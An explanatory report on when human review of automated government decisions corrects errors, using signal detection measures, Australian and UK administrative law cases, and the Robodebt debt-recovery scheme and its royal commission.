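# What makes human review of automated government decisions more than a rubber stamp

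## What human review is, and how to tell whether it corrects errors

Government agencies use software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as how much benefit a person receives, whether a visa application succeeds, or whether someone owes money to the state. Australian social security law has allowed computer programs to make decisions since 2001. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, counts 46 pieces of federal legislation with such provisions. Most of the systems apply fixed rules, such as a payment formula copied from a statute. Some use machine learning, which infers its rules from past cases.

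An automated decision is one that software makes alone or that an official makes by adopting the software's output. Either kind can be wrong about a particular person because the data are bad, the code misstates the law, or the rule does not fit the person's circumstances. Governments respond to this risk by promising that a human can review the result. How much that review helps depends a good deal on who does it and at what stage.

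### Four points at which a person may check

The earliest check is an official looking at the software's output and signing the decision before it leaves the agency. The Attorney-General's Department describes one arrangement in which the computer only gathers data and the official does the analysis, and another in which the computer recommends a decision and the official signs after "conducting no analysis of their own, or no significant analysis". The letter to the citizen may look the same in both cases.

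After an agency issues a decision, the person affected can often ask for internal review, in which another official at the agency, usually a more senior one, looks at the case again. The next stage is an appeal to a tribunal, which is independent of the agency. In Australia this is the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The last stage is a court.

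When an agency requires a signature, an official signs every file, whereas internal reviewers, tribunals and courts see only the cases that somebody contests. This difference matters for counting errors. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on people who work alongside AI systems, distinguishes a person who is a necessary link in the chain of decision from one who stands outside the chain and can step in. A signature requirement puts an official in the chain, but it doesn't ensure that anyone oversees the software, since the official can approve every file.

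### Merits review and judicial review

In merits review, the reviewer looks at the facts and law afresh and can replace the original decision with a new one. Internal reviews and tribunal appeals usually take this form. The standard account is in *Learning from merits review* (2024) by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies. The tribunal "stands in the shoes" of the original decision-maker and decides on all the evidence now available, including evidence the agency never had. It has to reach the correct or preferable decision, meaning the correct one where the law and facts allow only one answer and the preferable one where they allow several.

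In judicial review, a court decides whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best or correct one on the facts. A tribunal can set aside (cancel) a decision and substitute its own, while a court that finds a decision unlawful will typically remit it, which means sending it back to the agency to make again. So a tribunal may give a person with a miscalculated debt the right figure, whereas a court would typically order the agency to recalculate it.

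Tribunals are also cheaper and easier to reach. Australian social security appeals are free to lodge, and many applicants represent themselves, but waits vary by agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that in the eleven months to May 2024, the median case took 16 weeks from lodgement to resolution against Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, and 127 weeks against the Department of Home Affairs.

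Many Australian statutes also let a senior official inside an agency replace a computer's decision with a new one, but according to the Attorney-General's Department, most of these statutes do not require the official to do so on finding an error.

### Telling review from a rubber stamp

Nearly everyone agrees that a person who rubber-stamps software output provides no real safeguard, but few define the term. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), policies that condemn rubber-stamping supply no standard for deciding whether a given form of oversight is meaningful. One usable definition is that review is a rubber stamp if its result does not depend on whether the software was right. This covers an official who approves everything, and also one who changes every twentieth decision to look diligent.

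The override rate is the share of cases in which an official departs from what the software produced or recommended. It is the obvious thing to measure, since agencies can count overrides easily and a rate near zero looks suspicious. But the rate alone is not enough to identify a rubber stamp, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and that each decision has only two possible outcomes, so changing a decision either corrects an error or creates one.

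| Reviewer | Decisions changed | Errors fixed | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Changes 50 at random | 50 | about 5 | about 45 | about 140 |
| Changes 50, mostly wrong ones | 50 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Changes 200 at random | 200 | about 20 | about 180 | about 260 |

The second and third reviewers both override 5 per cent of decisions, but one leaves the public worse off than no review at all, while the other removes 40 per cent of the errors. The fourth reviewer overrides four times as often and does the most damage. A low override rate alone also proves nothing, because if only 10 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, a perfect reviewer would change just 10.

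Two rates distinguish these reviewers. The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer changes, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of right decisions that the reviewer changes. For the reviewer who changes 50 at random, both rates are 5 per cent. For the reviewer who mostly changes wrong decisions, the hit rate is 45 per cent and the false-alarm rate is about 0.6 per cent. Review is a rubber stamp when the two rates are equal, whether both are 0, 5 or 50 per cent.

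Psychologists call this way of scoring signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. The formula appears in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well job candidates check AI-assisted work:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and d′ measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The random reviewer scores 0, and the one who fixes 45 errors scores about 2.4. A separate number, the criterion, measures how much evidence a reviewer wants before changing an output, and two people with the same d′ can have quite different criteria. Accuracy and agreement with the software, the usual measures in research on human-computer interaction, do not separate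 d′ from the criterion, which is the main complaint in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026).

The 2026 paper on job candidates also gives a rule for how strict the criterion should be. The reviewer should change a decision when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by more than a certain ratio. That ratio is the number of right decisions for each wrong one, multiplied by the harm of overturning a right decision and divided by the harm of leaving a wrong one in place. In the example there are nine right decisions for each wrong one. If both mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should override only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely in a wrong case as in a right one. If leaving a false debt in place is nine times as bad as cancelling a true one, the ratio drops to one, and a good reviewer will override far more often. The right override rate depends on the error rate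 and the stakes, so no fixed percentage marks good review.

To compute a hit rate, an agency has to know which decisions were wrong, and it usually doesn't. To find out, it can decide a random sample of files again from scratch, including files that the official left alone. It can also plant known errors among real cases. Occasionally, a software malfunction produces errors that can be identified later. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline overrode the displayed risk scores more often when the software had miscalculated them.

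### One false debt

This section illustrates the problem with an invented case of income averaging, which means spreading a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight, whenever they earned it. Robodebt, a real Australian debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used this method. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the agency took a person's annual pay from tax office records, averaged it over the fortnights of the year, and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight. It then invited the person to rebut the inference that they had under-reported, and demanded the benefit back if they failed to do so.

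Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the year's $26,000 pay over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100. On the averaged figure, the person should have received 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 less in each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850, when the true debt is zero.

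The invented benefit rule is simpler and slightly milder than the real one. Under the test in Services Australia's *How your income changes your payment*, a single person without a dependent child can earn $150 a fortnight before the payment is reduced. The payment then falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income between $150 and $256, and by 60 cents for each dollar above $256. An income of $1,000 a fortnight would reduce the payment by $499.40, and the false debt would reach $6,492.20.

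Whether the error occurs depends on the employment period on record, because the software averaged pay over that period, as Glenn (2017) explained in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* when he was Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. If the record showed that this job lasted 13 fortnights, the average would be $2,000 for those fortnights and nothing for the rest, and no debt would arise. The example therefore assumes a record that covers the whole year, perhaps because the employer entered the full year by default. Glenn noted that averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Averages almost never match actual earnings. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis of government data in which almost no benefit recipients with earnings had fully stable ones.

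An official who rechecks every step behind the $5,850 will confirm the debt, because the annual total matches the tax record and the arithmetic is right. The mistake is the assumption that the person earned the same amount all year, and only payslips, bank statements or a call to the employer would expose it. Glenn concluded in 2017 that the scheme's debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department when it decided. That would be true of this person's debt even though the debt is wrong.

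### Authority, information and time

The invented debt suggests what a reviewer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four requirements for anyone who oversees a system: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. The first two correspond to authority and information. The paper doesn't list time separately, but treats time pressure as something that weakens the other requirements, first knowledge and in extreme cases power as well. This report treats time separately because agencies set it directly, through staffing and targets.

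Authority means that the reviewer may change the result and that the change takes effect. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which nobody acts on what the overseer does. Even an official with the formal power to override may let a doubtful output stand if each override requires a written report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that where managers measure throughput, reviewers have authority only if overriding does not hurt their careers.

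Information means access to facts that could show the output to be wrong, which in the debt case means the fortnightly pay. Explanations of how the software works are different and may not help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites evidence that making a model transparent reduced people's ability to notice its errors.

Time means both the minutes a reviewer has for each file and the weeks a person waits for an answer while a debt collector calls. The Australian scheme gives some idea of the pressure. Before automation, Glenn reports, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year and could write to employers for payroll records. For 2016–17 the department expected about 783,000 interventions, and it no longer asked employers for records.

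If these conditions are the right ones, review that lacks any of them should look like a rubber stamp, with a hit rate no higher than its false-alarm rate. Review that meets all three should do better, though it may still fall short because people also tend to follow automated output even when the evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments come closest to measuring whether review corrects errors. Researchers plant the errors, so they can calculate both rates directly, and they can vary what reviewers know or how much time they have. But participants often decide old or made-up cases, without a citizen waiting for the decision or a manager tracking how many files they finish. An experiment can therefore show that a condition affects reviewers without showing how large the effect would be in a benefits office.

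Override records come from real cases, but they usually include no independent finding on which outputs were wrong. A dispute over Robodebt shows how easily people misread such numbers. In about 20 per cent of cases the department raised no debt after contact with the person, and critics called this the error rate. Glenn rightly rejected the label, since some of the people the department questions will have innocent explanations. But the figure gives no reason to trust the debts raised in the other 80 per cent of cases, which would include the person with the $5,850 debt if they never found their payslips. Reviews of individual cases should accompany such rates, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends.

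Tribunal records contain an outside judgment on whether the agency erred, but only for people who appealed. Others do not appeal because they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. If a tribunal overturns 40 per cent of the decisions appealed to it, the agency may therefore make few errors overall or a great many.

Official inquiries can compel witnesses and documents, which helps them explain why an error survived several rounds of review. They tend to examine schemes that have already failed, so they are a poor guide to how often review works. They also depend on what officials tell them. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation found that Robodebt complied with the law, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the investigation.

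Court judgments establish that a particular decision or scheme was unlawful, but a court rarely needs to know how many other files were wrong. Data protection rules that require meaningful human involvement show what regulators expect of reviewers, but not how reviewers behave. Legal doctrine doesn't show that either, though it can establish, without any observation of reviews, whether a reviewer has the authority to correct errors. If the law forbids a reviewer to change the software's figure, the hit rate is zero, however much the reviewer knows and however long the review takes.

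## What the law lets a tribunal change and what it lets a court change

Until the 1970s, an Australian who disagreed with a federal official's decision could usually challenge it only in court, and only by showing that it was unlawful. In 1971 a government committee called this the basic fault of the system, because review "on the merits" was "usually what the aggrieved citizen is seeking". It recommended a general tribunal that could re-examine the facts, and Parliament created one with the Administrative Appeals Tribunal Act 1975. Justice Kirby recounts this history in *Shi v Migration Agents Registration Authority* (2008), a leading High Court of Australia case on what such a tribunal may do. The Administrative Review Tribunal now does the same work under a 2024 Act.

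### Making the decision again

The early tribunal had to settle whether to check the official's reasoning or make the choice itself. The Federal Court answered in *Drake v Minister for Immigration and Ethnic Affairs* (1979), which concerned a man the Minister had ordered deported after a criminal conviction. Two judges said the tribunal must ask whether the decision was "the correct or preferable one on the material before the Tribunal".

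*Drake* also dealt with policy. The tribunal had relied heavily on the Minister's deportation policy, and the court sent the case back so that the tribunal could make up its own mind. A tribunal may give weight to a lawful policy, but it can't uphold a decision merely because the decision matches the policy. Much of an agency's program is policy too, because someone at the agency had to choose how to turn a statute into steps a computer can follow. A tribunal that confirmed only that the program had run as designed would repeat the mistake in *Drake*.

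Section 43 of the 1975 Act gave the tribunal "all the powers and discretions" of the person who made the decision. The tribunal could affirm the decision (leave it as it was), vary it, or set it aside. If it set the decision aside, it could substitute its own or send the matter back to the agency with directions or recommendations. Section 105 of the 2024 Act keeps these options, according to *Decision-making powers in the Administrative Review Tribunal*, a guide by the law firm Hall & Wilcox that matches the old and new provisions.

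The law treats a tribunal's substituted decision as the agency's own, according to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Handbook of ART Legal Procedure* (2025). The substituted decision normally takes effect from the same date as the one it replaces, although some social security decisions follow different date rules.

*Shi* shows that a tribunal can change a decision because of what happened after it was made. In July 2003 the authority that regulates migration agents cancelled Shi's registration as an agent for breaches of its code of conduct. By the time the tribunal decided the case in September 2005, Shi had worked under supervision for more than two years with no evidence of further breaches, and the tribunal replaced the cancellation with a caution on conditions. The authority argued that the tribunal should have considered only the facts as they stood in 2003. According to the High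 Court of Australia's summary, all five judges rejected that argument, though one dissented on whether the tribunal could impose the conditions. Justice Kirby reasoned that officials should generally use the most current information they have, so a tribunal deciding in an official's place should too.

The 2024 Act also helps the tribunal get that information. The Act's standard rules give the agency 28 days after the tribunal notifies it of an appeal to hand over its reasons and every relevant document it holds, including documents that legal professional privilege would otherwise protect. The agency must also hand over any relevant document it obtains later. The tribunal can order a fuller statement of the evidence behind a finding, and it can summon anyone it reasonably believes to have relevant information, such as an employer or a bank, usually with at least 14 days' notice. These powers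 matter for a scheme like Robodebt, in which the department had stopped asking employers for payroll records.

A tribunal that can accept new evidence may still have to disregard later events. Justice Kirby gave the example of a pension that depends on a person's circumstances each fortnight, where review of a decision may have to stick to the facts at the time of that decision. A tribunal reviewing a debt from 2015 could accept payslips found in 2019, because they show what the person earned in 2015. The person's loss of a job in 2018 would be irrelevant, because it didn't change those earnings.

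The United Kingdom has a similar limit in statute. A person who disputes a benefit decision normally asks the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider it and can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that can replace the department's decision. Under section 12 of the Social Security Act 1998, the tribunal must ignore circumstances that did not exist when the department decided, so a claimant whose health got worse after the decision would need to make a new claim. The tribunal can still accept evidence submitted after the decision about earlier circumstances, such as an old medical report. A further appeal, to the Upper Tribunal, is limited to points of law.

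### Policing the limits of a power

In judicial review, the court leaves the merits of a decision to the agency. Justice Brennan gave the standard Australian explanation in *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (1990). Quin, a former magistrate, wanted the Attorney-General to consider him for a place on a new court without comparing him with other applicants, and a majority of the High Court refused to order this. Justice Brennan said that a court declares and enforces the legal limits of a power, that choices within those limits belong to whoever holds the power, and that a court has no general authority to cure injustice or error.

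Australian courts, though, have the final say on what a statute means and do not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous provision, as Huggins notes in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), an article on automated decisions and administrative law. If programmers have built a mistaken reading into the code, the court will not accept it just because it was plausible.

A court can find a decision unlawful on several grounds that apply readily to software. One is that the agency had no evidence for a fact it relied on. In a 2015 lecture quoted by Huggins, Robert French, then Chief Justice, listed findings that the evidence can't support among the ways official reasoning breaks the law. When software fills in missing data with an assumption, its decisions are open to challenge on this ground. In a 2019 order, for example, the Federal Court noted that a debt based on averaged tax data lacked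 "probative material".

A decision is also unlawful if the official considered a factor that the statute excludes or ignored one that it requires. This can happen in a program if its designers include an excluded factor in a risk score, or if the input form has no field for a required one.

Fettering a discretion means applying a fixed rule where the statute calls for judgment in the individual case. Code that follows "if this, then that" rules is designed to do this. Huggins gives the example of the Australian tax office's power to waive interest on a late tax bill where special circumstances make this fair and reasonable. No list of conditions written in advance could cover every special circumstance.

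Under the rule against unlawful delegation, only the person Parliament gave a power to, or someone that person may lawfully appoint, can use it. Software is neither, so many Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as the responsible official's own. The decision must still be supported by evidence and follow a correct reading of the law.

Fair procedure normally entitles people to know the case against them and to answer it before an official decides. It also requires an impartial decision-maker, and Huggins argues that this requirement fits software badly. The legal test is whether a fair-minded observer might think that the decision-maker did not bring an impartial mind to the case. An unprejudiced official may still adopt the output of a program that its programmers trained on skewed data. Huggins doubts that the test would apply to the programmers either, because the High Court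 has held that a personal interest held by people who supply information does not necessarily taint the final decision.

Even when a ground for challenging a decision applies, the challenger needs proof, and agencies do not always disclose their code. Huggins cites a 2015 case in which the Australian Electoral Commission successfully resisted a freedom of information request for its vote-counting source code. Judges who can see the code may still need an expert to explain what it does.

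### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

A court can review a decision only if one has been made. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court split over whether a computer-generated letter amounted to a decision.

Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, of which about $335,000 was interest, and asked it to waive the interest. In December 2014 an official typed some details into a template and did not check the letter the computer produced before sending it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, a sum that included interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. The tax alone came to about $821,000, so the office appeared to have given up nearly all the interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. Eight months later, another official refused the waiver and said the office had sent the letter by mistake. The office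 eventually waived part of the interest, and Pintarich went to court to hold the office to the letter's terms.

As Huggins recounts, two of the three judges held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The official had never decided to waive the interest, so the letter did not record a decision and the office was free to go back on it. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought whether there is a decision depends on the facts and the context. The official was responsible for the request, had discussed it with Pintarich and his accountant, and had entered the details that produced the letter. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

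Huggins prefers the dissent and warns that the majority's approach may put fully automated discretionary decisions beyond review under the main federal judicial review statute. That would give agencies what other scholars have called a "perverse incentive" to remove humans from the process. This concern is serious but has limits. The majority described its ruling as one about the tax interest provision, although a later judge has drawn on it more widely. Pintarich lost a benefit because the letter was not a decision, but the same argument could also help a person who received an automated demand, who could claim that nobody had decided they owed the money. If they knew of this argument, they might ask a court to declare that the demand had no legal effect.

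The problem is smaller for social security because the legislation treats a computer's decision as the official's own. *Pintarich* matters most for letters and notices produced under statutes without such a provision. It also shows that the courts may expect an official to have reached a conclusion even where, as Huggins points out, no rule requires the official to read what the computer has written.

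### What the official knew about the software

An official who reads a system's output and signs it has made a decision, but an English court can still examine whether the official found out enough before signing. The test comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1976). A newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, which choose pupils by ability, and dropped an approved plan to replace them. The minister thought the council could not select pupils in time for the new school year, partly because teachers were threatening not to help, and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers'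 threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils without their help.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty to inquire applies when officials rely on artificial intelligence. If a system materially influences a decision, Huq says, the authority should investigate the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much it has to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. Huq aims the argument at decisions that an official signs because the UK's new data protection safeguards apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement.

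Suppose a British official signed the invented debt of $5,850 knowing only that the system had flagged it. An ordinary check of the person's file would find nothing wrong. On Huq's view, the authority would also need to know how the system reached its figures and how often they were wrong for people with irregular work. A court could quash the debt if the authority lacked this information, even if the official had read the whole file.

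The duty is not demanding, however. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court in London held that deciding how much to inquire is mainly up to the authority. A court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for decisions that depend heavily on AI, and suggests closer review where important interests are at stake. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability may become essential to a rational decision.

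Huq is probably right that the standard can extend this far, but meeting it would not guarantee careful review. An authority could commission one good study of the system's accuracy and then let its officials approve every output. The study would help a court judge whether the authority had acted rationally, but it would not show an official which cases the system had got wrong.

### The invented debt by each route

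The invented debt of $5,850 came from averaging half a year's pay over a whole year, and the person in fact owes nothing.

Suppose the person goes to the tribunal after losing an internal review. The agency sends its file, which contains the annual pay figure, the person's reports of no income, and the calculation. Often only the person takes an active part at this stage of a social security appeal, so the tribunal member has to do most of the questioning. The member asks what the person earned in each fortnight on benefit. The person can produce payslips or bank statements, and if these are missing, the member can summon the employer's payroll records. The records show $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest. The member applies the benefit formula to each fortnight separately, finds no overpayment, sets the debt aside and substitutes a decision that the person owes nothing.

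A person may still win if nobody can find any records. Huggins notes that the government has to prove a welfare debt exists, and agrees with the scholar Terry Carney that averaged tax data falls well short of the proof required. The tribunal could therefore set the debt aside as unproven. But the agency may keep collecting during the appeal, because under the general rules an appeal does not suspend a decision unless the tribunal orders a stay.

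Now suppose the person goes to court instead. The judge looks at the agency's reasons, the law, and the material the agency had when it decided. Payslips found since then would do little to help, because the judge does not decide what the person earned. The judge asks whether the agency had any evidence of what the statute required it to establish, which was income in each fortnight. The agency had only an annual total, so it had misread the law and had no evidence for its finding. The judge quashes the debt and orders the agency to decide again according to law.

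The person has won without needing any payslips, but the court has not decided that they owe nothing. The agency can get the fortnightly figures from the employer and close the case, or it can make a new finding that the person has to contest again. Small differences in the facts affect which route helps.

| Change to the example | Tribunal | Court |
|---|---|---|
| The agency gets a payroll record, but the employer entered the wrong dates | Can believe the person's bank statements and cancel the debt | Will probably leave the debt in place, because the agency had evidence for it |
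| The agency never explains how it worked out the figure | Hears the person and decides afresh | Can quash the debt for unfair procedure if a proper reply might have changed the result |
| Officials may waive a debt in special circumstances, but the program never considers it | Can grant the waiver | Can order the agency to consider a waiver |
| A statute makes the averaged figure final | Must apply the averaged figure | Must apply it too, unless the statute itself is invalid |

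The payroll record with the wrong dates shows most clearly what people lose when they can only go to court. The agency followed the law and still reached the wrong answer, and a reviewer limited to legality cannot correct such an error.

### The limit on substitution

The last row of the table follows from the source of the tribunal's authority. The tribunal has the powers of the official who made the decision and is bound by the same restrictions. The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Frugtniet v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2019).

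In 2014 the commission, which regulates financial services, banned Frugtniet from the credit business as not a fit and proper person. Frugtniet had convictions in the United Kingdom from 1978 and a finding of guilt in Australia from 1997. Both were "spent", meaning that they were old enough and the sentences light enough that the law barred the commission from considering them. Another provision exempted tribunals from this bar. The tribunal therefore considered both and upheld the ban. A single judge of the Federal Court agreed that the tribunal could consider them, and so did the court on appeal.

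All seven High Court judges disagreed. The provision about tribunals removed a general bar, but the tribunal still had to answer the same question as the commission. Four of the judges pointed out that otherwise the tribunal could send the case back because of the old convictions, which the commission would then have to ignore. Or it could substitute a decision that the law would treat as the commission's own, although the commission could never lawfully have made it. The tribunal and the agency are parts of one administrative process, so the tribunal must also ignore anything that the agency must ignore.

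*Frugtniet* concerned a matter that an official must disregard, but the judges' reasoning also covers matters that an official must accept. If a statute sets a person's entitlement at whatever a program calculates, the correct decision is to adopt the program's figure, and a tribunal must adopt it too. Australian aged care law gives this kind of force to an algorithm's classification of a person's needs. Donnelly (2024) likewise describes the new Administrative Review Tribunal as deciding afresh but under the same legal constraints as the original official.

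The limit depends on the wording of the statute. Parliament can give a tribunal wider powers than the agency has, though the High Court expects it to do so clearly. If a provision treats a computer's decision as the official's own, the tribunal can still change that decision, because the official could have decided differently. Under *Drake*, a program that embodies only agency policy doesn't bind the tribunal either. Some statutes may fix the formula but leave open the facts that go into it, and a tribunal could then correct the person's recorded income or address and reapply the formula. The main questions are therefore whether the law binds the official to the program's output and, if it does, whether anyone can still question the inputs.

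### Why courts leave the merits alone

There are three main arguments against giving courts a tribunal's powers, even in light of the invented debt, and some are stronger than others.

The constitutional argument for limiting courts is that judges should not run the government. The Australian Constitution strictly separates judicial power from other government power, and a judge who decided how much benefit a person should get would be doing an administrator's job. A tribunal can decide this because it is, as Justice Smithers said in a 1979 case, "an instrument of government administration". The separation also restricts tribunals, because only a court can authoritatively decide whether an agency acted within its legal power, as the Federal Court of Australia said in a later case about tax agents. The court added that the tribunal's fresh decision had in effect overtaken any error the agency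 had made about its power. A tribunal can therefore replace a bad decision without anyone ruling on whether the method behind it was lawful.

The argument from expertise is that agencies know their field and judges don't. It is strong in a case like *Quin*, where the official has to compare several candidates and a court that hears from one of them cannot assess the rest. It is much weaker for the invented debt, where the dispute is over what an employer paid in a particular fortnight. It also doesn't count against tribunals in the same way, because the 1975 Act allowed for non-lawyer members with special knowledge of the subject, and a tribunal may give weight to the original official's expertise when it makes its own decision.

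The argument from general effect is strongest where software is involved. A tribunal that cancels one false debt leaves the program unchanged. At one stage Robodebt produced 20,000 discrepancy notices a week, according to Huggins, and no tribunal could correct errors one at a time at that rate. If a court holds the method unlawful, its reasoning applies to every debt made in the same way, including those nobody has appealed.

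This advantage depends on a suitable case reaching a judge. The High Court held in 1921 that federal courts can't give advisory opinions, so an agency can't ask one whether its code follows the statute before it switches the system on. Somebody has to receive a decision and then challenge it in court. Huggins considers this a serious gap because a mistake in code can affect far more people before a judge sees it than a mistake by one official can.

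The 2024 Act is meant to give some tribunal decisions a wider effect. The tribunal's president can refer a case that raises an issue of significance to administrative decision-making to a special panel of two or three members. The panel's ruling normally becomes a "guidance decision", which other tribunal members must have regard to in cases with similar facts or issues. According to the Administrative Review Tribunal's handbook, they do not have to follow it, and their decisions remain valid even if they do not consider it.

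## The Robodebt inquiry: why tribunal rulings did not stop an unlawful scheme

Robodebt went through every kind of review described so far. Officials inside the agency reconsidered individual debts, the tribunal cancelled hundreds of them, and a court held the method unlawful. The scheme still ran from its April 2015 pilot until November 2019. In August 2022 the government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, to find out why. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published its *Report* in July 2023.

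### How a tax record became a debt

The Department of Human Services (now Services Australia), which paid benefits, proposed the scheme in early 2015 to save money. Its officers had been investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year between declared income and tax records. The department now planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years.

*Report* (2023), the Tasmanian Times' reprint of the commission's preface and overview, describes how the department planned to handle that number. A letter told the person to go online and explain the difference between the two records. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the tax office's figure, the software averaged the pay and calculated a debt. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, deduct money from the person's current benefit, take a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

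Disproving the debt was hard. The reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful. Letters went to addresses that people had left years before, and staff deliberately omitted the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Even people who responded could end up with a false debt. If they confirmed a correct employer name and yearly pay total, the system then averaged their pay without warning them.

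The department had evidence of this before the full launch in September 2016. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, the commission concluded that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews could therefore be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

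Staff could have caught some of these errors, but the scheme's savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. In January 2017 a long-serving worker at Centrelink, the department's benefits service, described the problems to a journalist. According to a summary of the worker's account, the software had, among other faults, counted income twice because it failed to match an employer's name correctly, and officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. The official response was that the claims were incorrect. The department later introduced a manual check, which the commission read as a tacit admission that some of the claims were right. If the worker's account was accurate, officers had no authority to use the information they needed to correct the errors, even though they already had it.

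Officials also had reason to doubt that the method was lawful. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not fit the legislation, because benefits depend on income in each fortnight. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

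Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports that the scheme raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. The government eventually repaid or wrote off $1.751 billion, including $746 million in refunds to about 381,000 people. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation.

### Internal review

A person who disputed a debt first had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider it, a step the department had added without any basis in the legislation. An authorised review officer then had to review the decision, which the law does require before anyone can go to the tribunal. Carney describes a departmental practice of delaying or refusing to make the formal decision that a person needs in order to appeal, which left some people arguing with the department indefinitely.

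Human officers carried out the internal reviews and could change a debt. Testimony in January 2023 from Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's reviews, shows what they would accept as evidence. The Goulburn Post reported that there was a view within the department that officials could rely on tax office data when they could not reach an employer. When counsel for the commission put it to Bundy that there had been no evidence to support such a debt, she conceded that "in hindsight" it had been "a flawed assumption".

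On that assumption, an internal reviewer of any seniority would uphold the invented debt of $5,850 whenever the person had no payslips and the employer did not answer the phone. Reviewers could correct an averaged debt if the person produced fortnightly records, but in those cases the person, not the reviewer, had found the error. For everyone else, reviewers checked only whether the department had followed its own method.

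No one knows how many people lost at this stage, because the department did not label Robodebt cases in its records. To count the cases that had reached the tribunal, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspiciously even runs of fortnightly earnings, since real earnings usually vary. Carney says doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible.

Bundy's evidence also shows that the tribunal's decisions did not reach the people who might have learned most from them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that she admitted she had never read a major 2017 tribunal ruling that robodebts were not legally enforceable.

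### What the tribunal decided

At the time, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal heard social security appeals. One of its members, Terry Carney, was an emeritus professor of law at the University of Sydney who had spent almost 40 years deciding such appeals. On 8 March 2017 he ruled that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful, and he reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

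The government has to prove that a debt exists, and an annual income total cannot show what a person earned in any particular fortnight. Carney says that the department reversed the burden of proof. A person's silence doesn't supply the missing evidence, because losing payslips doesn't show that someone's income was steady.

Published counts differ, but on each of those below, most members who considered the question rejected averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* says the commission's report found 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because it rested on averaging. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, told Parliament in August 2023 that the figure was 424. The commission had issued a corrected report a few days after the first, which may explain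 the difference. Carney refers to about 210 first-tier decisions that held Robodebt unlawful, perhaps leaving out those that only found a particular debt unproven.

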